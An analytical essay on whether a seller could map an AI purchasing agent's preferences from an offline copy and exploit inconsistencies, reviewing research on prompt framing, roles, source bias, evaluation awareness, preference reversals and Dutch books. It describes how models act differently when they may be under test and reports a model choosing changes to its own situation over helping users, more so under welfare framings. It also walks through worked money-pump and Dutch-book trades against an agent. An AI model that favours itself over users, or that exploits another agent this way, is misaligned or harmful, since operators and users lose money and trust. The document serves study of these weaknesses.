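The results do not give the wholesaler grounds to treat the answers to a bare question as the model's real preferences and the effect of a task as a distortion of them. Of the five prompts in the utility experiment, the neutral one differed second most from the rest, after the Reddit one. In the country experiment, all five models favoured the Global North more under the neutral prompt than they did on average across tasks, so the neutral results were not in the middle there either.

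The reasoning that Trhlik and colleagues collected under the neutral prompt was formal, rather like a school essay, and hedged more than the text from any other task. It usually reached a verdict in the final third, while the news articles reached one around the midpoint.

Every token in a prompt can affect the answer, so no prompt is free of context. A question on its own may resemble one from a survey or an exam, and the model produces text to match. Even the neutral prompt in Trhlik and colleagues' list asked for a written comparison.

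Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of this evidence. They used a handful of writing tasks, all in English and none involving a purchase. They also did not identify why choices varied by task. A task might change a model's preferences, or it might change what the model infers the user expects. The second explanation is plausible for a Reddit post, which has to argue for a position that will interest its readers. Under either explanation, preferences measured in one task mispredict choices in another, but a response to the user's wishes would not be an inconsistency that someone could exploit.

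*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes simple statistical predictors trained on activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The predictors revealed a single direction in the activations that tracks the models' choices between tasks as those choices shift across prompts and situations. In these two models, then, a change of context seems to alter the values that a shared mechanism assigns to the options. This finding does not explain why a particular context raises one value and lowers another.

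### System prompts and roles

System prompts often give an agent a role. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of roles on ten open-weight models. They used a game in which player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, the two players divide the pot as proposed. If B refuses, A keeps all of it, so a player A who cares only about money offers nothing.

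The researchers cast the model as player A in a first-person account, as player A in a third-person account, or as an adviser to A. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended offering about 6% of the pot as an adviser, but offered about 29% as a first-person player and about 51% as a third-person one. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1% as an adviser to about 45% in either player role. The role made little or no difference for Gemma 3, which always offered nothing, and Phi 4, which stayed near an even split.

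Some of this difference may be justified, because an adviser owes loyalty to a client and a player can be generous with its own money. But the first-person and third-person versions give the model the same position in the game, and Mistral Small 3.2's results still differed by 22 points between them. A purchasing agent spends a client's money, so it partly resembles both the adviser and the player. If the wholesaler asks its copy "What would you pay?", the copy may answer as generously as a player while the live agent bargains like an adviser.

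Cook and colleagues also changed the story while keeping the structure of the player's payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer to sell a position at a discount, and receives its full value if the buyer refuses. The best discount is zero, as is the best offer in the original game. Both Llama 4 models offered zero in the currency versions. Models generally moved towards zero as the stories became more anonymous and less like sharing a pot. People also tend to give less when social distance is greater, so this may not be an error. But a wholesaler who learned from the textbook game that an agent gives away half of a pot should not expect the same in a trade.

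Personas, by contrast, had little effect on most models. The researchers told the models to respond as fictional people, using 60 personas from a public dataset that each gave an age, a job, a home town and a short biography. The choice of persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models. Moving the persona between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 18 percentage points of the pot, compared with at most 3 points in the other models. An exploiter who knows the text of a system prompt may therefore still get the wrong answer from some models if they paste it into the user's message instead.

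Short role instructions can have smaller average effects. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) measured how often models gave the rational answer to questions about preferences. One role prompt raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, while telling the models to act as a retail investor lowered it by about 4. The retail-investor prompt had no detectable effect on questions about beliefs. Guler et al. (2025) found that ChatGPT resembled human decision-makers, including in some of their biases, when told to take a human role, and was more consistent when told to act as an AI. The number of inconsistencies an exploiter finds may therefore depend on the role it gives the copy. For example, a copy that plays a human shopper may show biases that the deployed agent lacks.

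Knowing the agent's instructions would not be enough to predict its trades, because models do not always follow instructions accurately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical decisions, using GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether it would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers they estimated the penalty each model placed on a missed illness relative to a false alarm. They then put specific penalties into the prompt and repeated the estimate.

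All the models had difficulty applying the costs they were given. Suppose an operator tells its purchasing agent that a late delivery is three times as bad as a scratched chair, and the wholesaler learns this. If purchasing resembles diagnosis in this respect, the agent's actual trade-off may match neither the model's default nor the operator's three-to-one ratio. The wholesaler would have to give its copy the same instruction and measure the resulting trade-off.

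The wording of a prompt can change which tasks a model appears to prefer. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a test in which the model chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 3,600. Anthropic used these choices to rate each task in the way that chess organisations rate players. It then changed the framing, for example by telling the model that other agents would complete the leftover tasks, or by asking which task seemed more enjoyable. The ratings under most framings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89, but when the prompt asked the model to pick the more helpful task, the correlation with its usual preferences was only 0.48.

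That last framing changes the question, so a different answer is no surprise. The result is still a warning for anyone mapping a commercial agent's preferences. Operators normally instruct agents to be helpful to a customer, and asking a copy what it would like to do doesn't measure what the agent prefers under that instruction.

The second set of tests asked Claude Mythos Preview to choose between a change that would improve its own situation and giving a user minor help, such as saving them several hours of work. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. But the majority answer depended on the framing. The model chose the change to its own situation 59% of the time when the prompt had no added framing, and between 83% and 91% of the time when the prompt either began with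 "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team" or noted that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 47% to 80% with the first addition and to 90% with the second.

The 8% figure measures agreement among rewordings within one framing, not the effect of changing the framing, so an exploiter who saw only that figure would overestimate the map's reliability. Claude Mythos Preview behaved roughly like Salant and Rubinstein's choosers with one preference ordering per frame. However, the ranking of the tested models by willingness to choose their own welfare was the same under every framing. A map might therefore show which of two models is more likely to accept an offer, even if it gets both acceptance rates wrong.

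### Sources in retrieved text

Agents that search the web read text labelled with the name of its source, such as a shop, newspaper or journal. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether these names alone affect what a model selects (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). They gave twelve models pairs of items with the same meaning, such as two versions of a news story, labelled with different sources. They also asked the models directly which source was better. The sources included 70 online shopping platforms.

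Several models, especially the larger ones, had strong and predictable preferences for particular sources. These preferences were weaker for shopping platforms and journals than for news outlets. The match between models' direct answers and their selections varied widely by model and kind of source. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers, but it favoured those with more followers when selecting between stories. Khan and colleagues conclude that an audit has to resemble deployment closely to find the preferences that a model will act on. Asking a copy whether it trusts the wholesaler's shop is therefore a poor substitute for showing it two product listings.

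The preferences also depended on the subject. The models selected the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. They selected Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. These differences are sensible, since a shop's reputation for electronics is little guide to the quality of its groceries, but a map with a single score for each shop would not capture them.

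Other differences had nothing to do with merit. Models often responded differently to a source's age than to its founding year, though both give the same information. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the name, but only 53% when it saw the organisation's X handle. Instructing models to disregard a news story's source largely failed, although simple prompts did influence their choices between sellers on Amazon. The twelve models were fairly small ones, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

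Other parts of the prompt can favour an option more openly. *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* describes a test in which models decided whom to save in emergencies. The prompts included cues, such as a user's request or a remark about social norms, in matched pairs that differed only in which group they favoured. The cues often shifted the decisions significantly. A tester could use the same design for purchasing by adding a line that praises leather chairs to one prompt and the same line about mesh chairs to another, then measuring how far each line shifts the choice.

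To reproduce all this, the wholesaler would need to know which pages the agent will find, what they will contain then, and what the user has written. It can copy its own product page into the prompt exactly, but it would mostly have to guess the surrounding reviews, rival listings and emails.

### Whether a model recognises a test

An exploiter could try to close these gaps by imitating the deployed agent's full prompt. But the model might still recognise the exchange as a test and answer differently.

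Recent models show signs of telling tests from real use. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions the possibility of an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did. The model also appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations. Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour so far but considers the trend worth watching closely.

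The finding about internal representations is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem, because test prompts differ from real ones in length, tone and detail, and some difference inside the network is expected. An exploiter cares whether that difference changes the choice, and Anthropic's conclusion there is fairly reassuring for them. However, the card's findings on behaviour cover matters such as misuse, flattery and risky actions, not purchases. A modest average effect could still reverse a close choice between two chairs.

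Models can also recognise a puzzle without regarding it as an evaluation. Cook and colleagues found that models often cited academic research on money-sharing games when explaining their offers in one. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. In early trials of a task about accepting job offers, many models immediately identified it as a standard economic model of job search. These responses suggest that the currency version of the sharing game worked partly because it drew models away from this literature. Standard tests for money pumps and inconsistent bets carry the same risk. A model may recognise the textbook problem and give the textbook answer, but fail to recognise the same problem in a series of ordinary-looking trades. An offline copy could therefore pass such a test while an agent running the same model loses money.

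The direction of the error is hard to predict. Cook and colleagues cite an experiment by Salecha and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone would judge its answers. If purchases show a similar effect, the copy might appear fairer or more careful than the deployed agent. But a model might also be less careful with a choice it treats as hypothetical.

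The wholesaler can check part of this by asking the offline copy about the same two chairs both in a bare question and in a realistic purchasing job, with a budget, a storeroom inventory and some reviews. If the answers differ, it should use those from the realistic job, whether they differ because of the task itself or because the copy recognized a test. But the realistic job may still contain clues that it is a test, such as an invented company that appears nowhere else or a checkout page that doesn't work. To find out how much these clues matter, the wholesaler would have to compare its predictions with the deployed agent's real purchases.

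## Choosing, pricing and acting

Even a wholesaler that reproduces the agent's whole prompt can go wrong by asking for a different kind of answer. A response mode is the form an answer takes, such as choosing between options, naming a price, stating a principle or acting. The wholesaler records both choices (mesh or leather) and prices (what a longer warranty is worth) in its map, assuming that both come from the same preferences. If the copy chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other, at least one of those answers will mispredict some trades. The contradiction might also be a source of profit.

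### Preference reversal in people

Psychologists found this contradiction in people more than fifty years ago. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews the research, much of which used pairs of bets like the following. The safer bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average the first pays $3.86 and the second $3.85. Subjects say which bet they would rather play, and separately put a price on each. Many choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, which is called a preference reversal. Far fewer choose the riskier bet but price the safer one higher.

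Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who first reported the effect in 1971, had predicted it because they had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they gave depended mostly on the amounts to win. With imaginary bets and selling prices, 42.5% of their subjects' choices were reversals of the predicted kind and 3.1% were of the opposite kind. They later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

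Economists suspected that the subjects had no reason to answer carefully. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott published *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, which reported experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work. Some of their subjects played or sold the bets for real money. To reward honest pricing, the experimenters drew a random offer for each bet. Subjects sold the bet at the offer price if it was at least their stated minimum, and otherwise kept it. Overstating the minimum therefore couldn't raise the sale price, but it could lose subjects a sale they wanted.

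The reversals persisted when subjects played for real money. Their prices conflicted with 70% of their choices of the safer bet, compared with 56% when they received a fixed fee. Braga shows that this increase depends on the measure, because subjects chose the safer bet less often when they played for real money. As a share of all choices, the predicted reversals fell slightly, from 29% to 26%. In *Preference Reversals*, a later reanalysis, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz argue that incentives for truthful answers bring choices and prices close enough together to fit stable preferences with random error. This matters to an exploiter, because a map can predict a systematic reversal but not the direction of a random error.

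Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who have to answer in dollars start from the dollar prize and don't adjust far enough for the chance of losing. A later experiment by Cubitt, Munro and Starmer supports part of this. When subjects valued each bet by naming an equally attractive chance of winning £10, the two kinds of reversal became about equally common. But starting from the dollar prize is probably not the full explanation, because people also seem to give the most important attribute extra weight when they choose. In one study of two road-safety programmes, 67% of respondents chose the one that would save more lives at a higher cost. When other groups filled in a missing cost to make the two programmes equally attractive, their answers implied that only 4% preferred that programme.

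Braga cautions that respondents' answers had no consequences for them, and that the question about equal attractiveness was vague. Still, purchases often involve the same trade-off between quality and cost. Suppose the wholesaler asks its copy what price would make a better chair exactly as attractive as a $150 one, and the copy answers $190. If models behave as people did, the agent might still choose the better chair at $220, and a wholesaler that relied on the copy's answer would give up $30.

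### Preference reversal in language models

An experiment in May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the classic reversal. It used 28 pairs of a safer and a riskier bet, and eight control pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For each pair, the experimenter asked three questions in separate sessions: which bet the model preferred, and the price at which it would sell each one. The experimenter asked each question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings of each model, for a total of 25,920 calls.

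Because the answers came from separate sessions, no single choice belongs with any particular pair of prices. The experimenter therefore calculated how often a choice and a pair of prices would conflict if drawn independently. Let c be the share of choices that favour the safer bet, and v the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

I = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

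The first term covers the classic reversal, and the second covers the opposite one. Suppose the model chooses the safer bet in 8 of 10 answers, so c = 0.8. It prices the riskier bet higher 60% of the time, the safer bet higher 30% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives v = 0.35. The rate is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

Some of that 59% could come from pairing noisy answers at random. The lower bound, |c − v|, is the disagreement that would remain if the answers were paired so that choices and prices agreed as often as possible. In the example, at most 35% of the pairings can favour the safer bet in both choice and price, and at most 20% can favour the riskier bet in both, so at least 45% must conflict.

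When probabilities were written as decimals, the main format, the inconsistency rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The 48.4% figure is weak evidence by itself, because a model answering at random would score 50%. The lower bounds, 34.2% and 27.1%, are stronger evidence, but they still include some noise. With only ten answers per question, random answering would produce an average bound of about 16%.

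The direction of the conflicts is the clearest sign of a systematic effect, because random answers would produce both kinds equally often. Subtracting the rate of one kind from the rate of the other gives c − v, how much more often the safer bet is chosen than given the higher price. The table compares the models with Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects, though the two groups saw different bets.

| Who answered | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Difference |
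|---|---|---|---|
| People, imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 39.4 points |
| People, imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 14.4 points |
| People, real bets, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 27.3 points |
| Models, lowest reasoning settings | 38.9% | 9.5% | 29.4 points |
| Models, highest reasoning settings | 25.4% | 5.3% | 20.1 points |

More reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from less noise. The part of the inconsistency rate above the lower bound fell from 14.2 points to 3.6, while the bound fell by only 7.1 points. The conflicts that remain at the highest reasoning settings are therefore mostly systematic, the kind a map could record.

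The inconsistency rate was low on the control pairs, so the models could compare bets when they did not have to trade probability against prize. The experiment does not show why they failed on the other pairs. Asking for a price may draw attention to the prize, as it seems to in people. The models may also answer each kind of question by a different but coherent method, or they may have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal. The experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning either, since a provider's reasoning setting can change several things at once. Visible answers were about ten times as long at the highest settings, although Gemini became more consistent without writing longer answers. The experiment also does not show whether a model would contradict itself within a single conversation.

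### Trading against a reversal

Suppose the wholesaler also sells sealed lots of used office furniture. The safer lot has a 90% chance of containing chairs worth $1,000, and the riskier lot has a 20% chance of containing chairs worth $4,500. Otherwise they contain scrap, so each is worth $900 on average. The copy chooses the safer lot, but prices it at $850 and the riskier one at $1,100. If the live agent acts on all these answers, the wholesaler can make three trades:

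| Trade | Wholesaler's cash | Wholesaler holds | Agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | $0 | Both lots | Neither lot |
| Sells the riskier lot for $1,100 | +$1,100 | Safer lot | Riskier lot |
| Swaps the safer lot for the riskier one | +$1,100 | Riskier lot | Safer lot |
| Buys back the safer lot for $850 | +$250 | Both lots | Neither lot |

The agent ends with no furniture and $250 less, the difference between its two prices. The wholesaler needs both lots in stock before it starts, and bears the cost of holding them if the agent stops halfway. The lots must also stay sealed until the last trade, because nobody would knowingly swap chairs for scrap.

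The first trade is the least certain. The copy named the lowest price at which it would sell the riskier lot, but the agent must buy it at that price. People typically demand more to give something up than they would pay for it, and the table of reversals shows that the systematic gap is much smaller with buying prices. The wholesaler should therefore ask its copy for a buying price for the riskier lot and a selling price for the safer one. If the copy would pay only $800 for the riskier lot, there is no profit.

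A second difficulty is that accepting or refusing a listed price is a choice. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people's choices between a bet and a fixed sum of cash matched the prices they had stated for the bets. They examined 620 reversals in which the sum lay between the subject's two prices. For example, a subject who had priced the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5 might choose between each bet and $4. In 65.5% of the reversals, the subject took the cash over either bet, even though they had priced the riskier bet above it. Only 10% were true cycles, in which the subject chose the safer bet over the riskier one, the riskier bet over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet.

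Someone who would rather have $4 than the riskier bet will not pay $5 for the bet. A seller who posts prices and waits for a yes or no would therefore gain nothing from most of these reversals. To use them, the seller needs the buyer to name a binding price, as in a sealed-bid auction. Experiments that asked only for choices also found some cycles. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found cycles in the direction of the classic reversal in 13.9% of 1,856 sets of three choices, and in the opposite direction in 2.9%.

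The May 2026 experiment did not offer the models a fixed sum in place of each bet, so it does not show whether their reversals would remain if they only made choices. The wholesaler could run that test on its copy. It could also work out the copy's price from a series of choices, by asking whether the copy would buy at $900, then at $1,000. In people, this works only if they can't see where the questions are leading. Gregory Fischer and colleagues used a series of choices between two jobs to find the salary that would make them equally attractive. The answers implied that 34% of subjects preferred the higher-paid job, close to the 36% implied when subjects named the salary directly. When the researchers mixed several series together to hide the purpose, the figure rose to 52%, close to the 48% who picked that job in a simple choice. An offline copy questioned in a new session each time never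 sees the series, so its choices should give a more suitable price for a shop with listed prices than a direct question would.

### Whether people learned, and whether an agent could

In two laboratory studies, experimenters traded against people's preference reversals for real money. In the first, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985), subjects were told that the experimenter could make any trade that matched their answers, but were not warned of a money pump. According to Braga, a subject who chose the safer bet, but priced it at $3 and the riskier one at $5, bought the riskier bet for $5, swapped it for the safer one and sold that back for $3. The $2 loss came out of an initial stake of $7.

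Each subject went through all six pairs twice. Those who faced these trades averaged 2.42 reversals in the first round and 1.60 in the second. In a group that faced no such trades, the average fell only from 1.89 to 1.68. The typical gap between the two prices in a reversal shrank in both groups, from $3.27 to $1.77 with the trades and from $4.79 to $3.41 without them. Losing money therefore seems to have reduced the number of reversals, but it did not come close to eliminating them.

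Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, repeated the trades on the same pair of bets until the subject became consistent. Of their 83 subjects, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losing trades. Braga reports that 16 subjects reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third. But the subjects had no chance of playing the bets, so they may have just learned to give answers that nobody could exploit through trades.

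Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that people learn the same lesson from ordinary markets. They argue that people outside the laboratory meet such obvious money pumps mainly in confidence tricks. In their experiment with repeated markets and no money pump, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decline. Some earlier evidence that market experience helps may reflect people moving their bids towards the last market price, which can remove a reversal without making their preferences more consistent.

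A purchasing agent with no record of past deals would learn nothing from one session to the next. Each session would resemble Chu and Chu's first pair, where more than a third of subjects reversed, without the later drop to 16 and then 7. The wholesaler could also spread the three trades over separate sessions, so that the agent knew what it owned but not how it got it. But a good record of purchases would let the agent notice the pattern across sessions as well as within one. The operator can also learn by checking the accounts, and then change the agent's instructions.

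People sometimes learned without losing anything. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment in which hypothetical examples of money pumps were enough to make people more consistent. An operator could put such examples in the system prompt but would have to test whether they help. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) let people watch the lotteries being played before deciding, which removed the reversals. An agent could get similar information from a table of past results, such as what earlier lots of furniture contained.

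*The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that stable preferences with random errors could not explain people's answers about purely hypothetical gambles, but could explain their answers when the experimenters played the gambles out, even without paying anyone. A copy that answers hypothetical questions might therefore show preference reversals that an agent with a history of real outcomes would not.

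### Stated principles and choices in context

An exploiter might skip the bets and ask the copy what principles it follows. The copy might say that a buyer should always take the cheapest chair that meets the specification, but the agent might not do so when it buys.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles models endorse with the choices they make, using 23 sets of questions about matters such as risk, fairness and returning favours. For each set, they measured how often a model endorsed a general principle across ten wordings, then how often its choices in concrete scenarios followed that principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, the closest to trading, the difference was 47 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini.

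These figures probably overstate how often the models broke their own principles. One general question asked whether people put attractiveness before money when they choose a partner, while the matching scenarios asked the model to choose a partner as Peter or as Kate. A model could answer these differently without breaking a principle of its own, because the general question only asked what people do. Other cases are harder to explain this way. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five others, but refused when the swerve would hit two. A rule of saving the most lives can't produce all three answers.

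The dating scenarios suggest that a model's stated reasons can leave out a factor that affected its choice. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner with the lower income when it answered as Peter, but the less attractive partner with the higher income when it answered as Kate. Only the names and genders had changed, yet the model explained Kate's choice by her need for a compatible partner and did not mention gender. If a purchasing agent's explanations have similar omissions, a wholesaler that relies on the offline copy's stated reasons may adjust the wrong feature of its offer.

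### Forced choices and indifference

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though they had prompted it to pick a side. Most experiments on models' preferences require a choice, so they record an answer even when the model has little or no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how 24 models respond when they can also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

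They worked with 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To get a stated ranking, they asked each model to compare the values two at a time. To get a revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each option served different values. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

When the models had to choose in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation varied greatly between models. It usually rose when they could answer the abstract comparisons neutrally but still had to decide the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the stated ranking then used only comparisons in which the model chose an option. When the models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, many did so most of the time, and the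 correlations fell to around zero or below.

That last result means that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on which answers the researcher allows. It also makes it harder to interpret a forced choice as a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had already suggested this when they treated a model's habit of always answering "A" as a sign of indifference. The result does not show that the models act against their values, because too few firm answers remained to produce a reliable ranking.

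Purchasing agents can often decline to choose by buying nothing, asking the user or waiting for another offer. Suppose the copy picks mesh over leather in 70 of 100 forced choices. When it may also answer "no preference", it picks mesh 15 times, leather 5 times and "no preference" 80 times. The forced choices are a fair guide to which chair the agent would buy if it had to buy one today, but a poor guide to whether it would pay $20 to swap a leather chair it already owns for a mesh one. Only 15 of the 100 answers show a firm preference for mesh when the copy can decline to choose. Every step of a money pump is a swap of this kind, so an exploiter needs to include the option of refusing in its questions.

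Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. The effect was inconsistent, and in the Claude models the rankings matched less closely. This result and the medical decisions that Yamin and colleagues studied both suggest that an agent's purchases may not follow the priorities in its prompt.

### Preferred outcomes as rewards

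Zhou and Ackerman, whose fitted utilities predicted held-out choices 94.4% of the time, also tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They entered their seven models in imaginary competitions to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one essay competition, the sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if the model wrote the best argument about replacing street parking with bike lanes.

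For each comparison, a model wrote one entry when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another when promised one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, with ties excluded, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

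The Zhou and Ackerman study is more informative than most null results because it detected other effects with the same tasks and judges. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to try as hard as it could, and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries whose prompts named no outcome. The null result held when differences in utility were larger and, in a test on the essays, when the models could reason first.

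One reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the study, objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a good answer, but models may be trained so strongly against helping with harm that they avoid it even in scenarios they doubt.

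Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference will affect behaviour in other contexts. This needs qualifying for purchases, because buying a chair means choosing between options, which the fitted utilities predict, whereas the competitions measured effort on a task where the model had nothing to choose. The null result therefore gives no reason to think that an agent will ignore its recorded preferences when it picks a chair. The 94.4% figure doesn't establish that it will follow them either, since the held-out choices came in the same format as the ones used for fitting. In a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarise, models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This evidence is closer to the case of purchases, because advising someone where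 to donate is much like recommending a purchase.

The result matters for the parts of a purchasing agent's job that take effort, such as searching for rival offers, checking a contract or arguing for a discount. Suppose the copy strongly prefers saving pandas to planting trees. If the wholesaler offers a chair that comes with a donation to panda conservation, the agent might choose that chair because of the donation. If the wholesaler instead promises the donation as a reward for completing the paperwork well, the experiment suggests that the agent will do the paperwork no better than it would for a tree-planting donation.

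## Probability judgements and guaranteed-profit bets

The wholesaler's map also records betting quotients, the prices at which the copy would buy or sell a bet. A purchasing agent makes such a bet whenever it pays for a guarantee. If the agent will pay the wholesaler up to $30 for cover that pays $100 if the chairs arrive after Friday, its betting quotient for a late delivery is 0.30. With enough of these prices, an exploiter can look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees it a profit, even if it forecasts deliveries no better than the agent does.

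### De Finetti's theorem

Some Dutch books are easy to spot, such as those built on prices for an event and its opposite that add up to more than the payout. Others can involve a dozen prices, no two of which conflict. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers every case. In the version Andrews gives, a set of prices for a finite number of events allows no Dutch book if and only if at least one probability distribution fits them all. Such prices are called coherent.

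If a distribution fits all the prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that breaks even on average can't make money in every outcome. The other half of the theorem, which matters more to an exploiter, is that a Dutch book exists whenever no distribution fits. A linear program, which is a standard calculation that maximises a quantity within fixed limits, can find the best one.

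The calculation starts with a list of the outcomes that the events can distinguish. Let M(i, j) be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(i) be the agent's price for a bet that pays 1 if event i happens. The exploiter chooses a stake b(i) for each event, positive to buy the bet from the agent and negative to sell it. The largest guaranteed profit is

L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σ b(i) · (M(i, j) − p(i)) ], where Σ |b(i)| ≤ 1

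The sum is the exploiter's profit in outcome j. The program finds the stakes that maximize this profit in the worst outcome. It limits total stakes because doubling every bet would double the profit, so L(p) is the profit per unit staked.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a share price. The model put the chance of a small fall at 0.4000 and the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but it put the chance of one or the other at 0.8167. With $100 bets, an exploiter buys the bet on a fall for $40.00 and the bet on a rise for $38.33, and sells the combined bet for $81.67, gaining $3.34. If the share moves a little in either direction, one of the two bought bets pays $100, which covers the $100 due on the combined bet. If it moves a lot, none of the bets pays out. The exploiter keeps the $3.34 in either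 case, a profit of about 0.011 per unit on total stakes of $300.

L(p) also measures how far the prices are from being coherent. It is the smallest amount for which changing each price by no more than that amount can make them coherent. In the example, raising the first two prices by 1.1 points and lowering the third by the same amount gives 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, so the first two sum to the third, apart from rounding.

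Coherent prices can still be inaccurate. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Someone with better information could expect to profit by betting against this forecaster, but the profit wouldn't be guaranteed. L(p) also depends on which events the exploiter asks about. Adding an event can increase the guaranteed profit but never reduce it, so a low L(p) for a short list of events doesn't show that the model's other prices are coherent.

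### Forecasts from fifteen models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that language models' probability judgements often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human errors. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reported that ChatGPT failed to recognise that some sentences had the same meaning, which left it open to Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Andrews and Sarkar added a measure of how much someone could make by exploiting all the inconsistencies in a set of answers together.

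The researchers gave each model a share's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four bands, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. Those bands combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. In the main version, the researchers asked about one event at a time, each in a new session, and didn't name the company. The sample had 100 stock-days, each a particular share on a particular date. Across 15 models and many variations of the prompt, they collected 365,100 answers.

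The mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Someone staking $1,000 against each model would make about $2 from GPT-OSS-120B and $199 from Mistral, on average. A mean profit of 0.199 also implies that, on an average stock-day, at least one of Mistral's answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

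Accuracy varied much less. The mean Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), ran from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But two models with similar forecasting records can differ greatly in how much a Dutch book against them would earn, so a wholesaler can't estimate that amount from accuracy alone.

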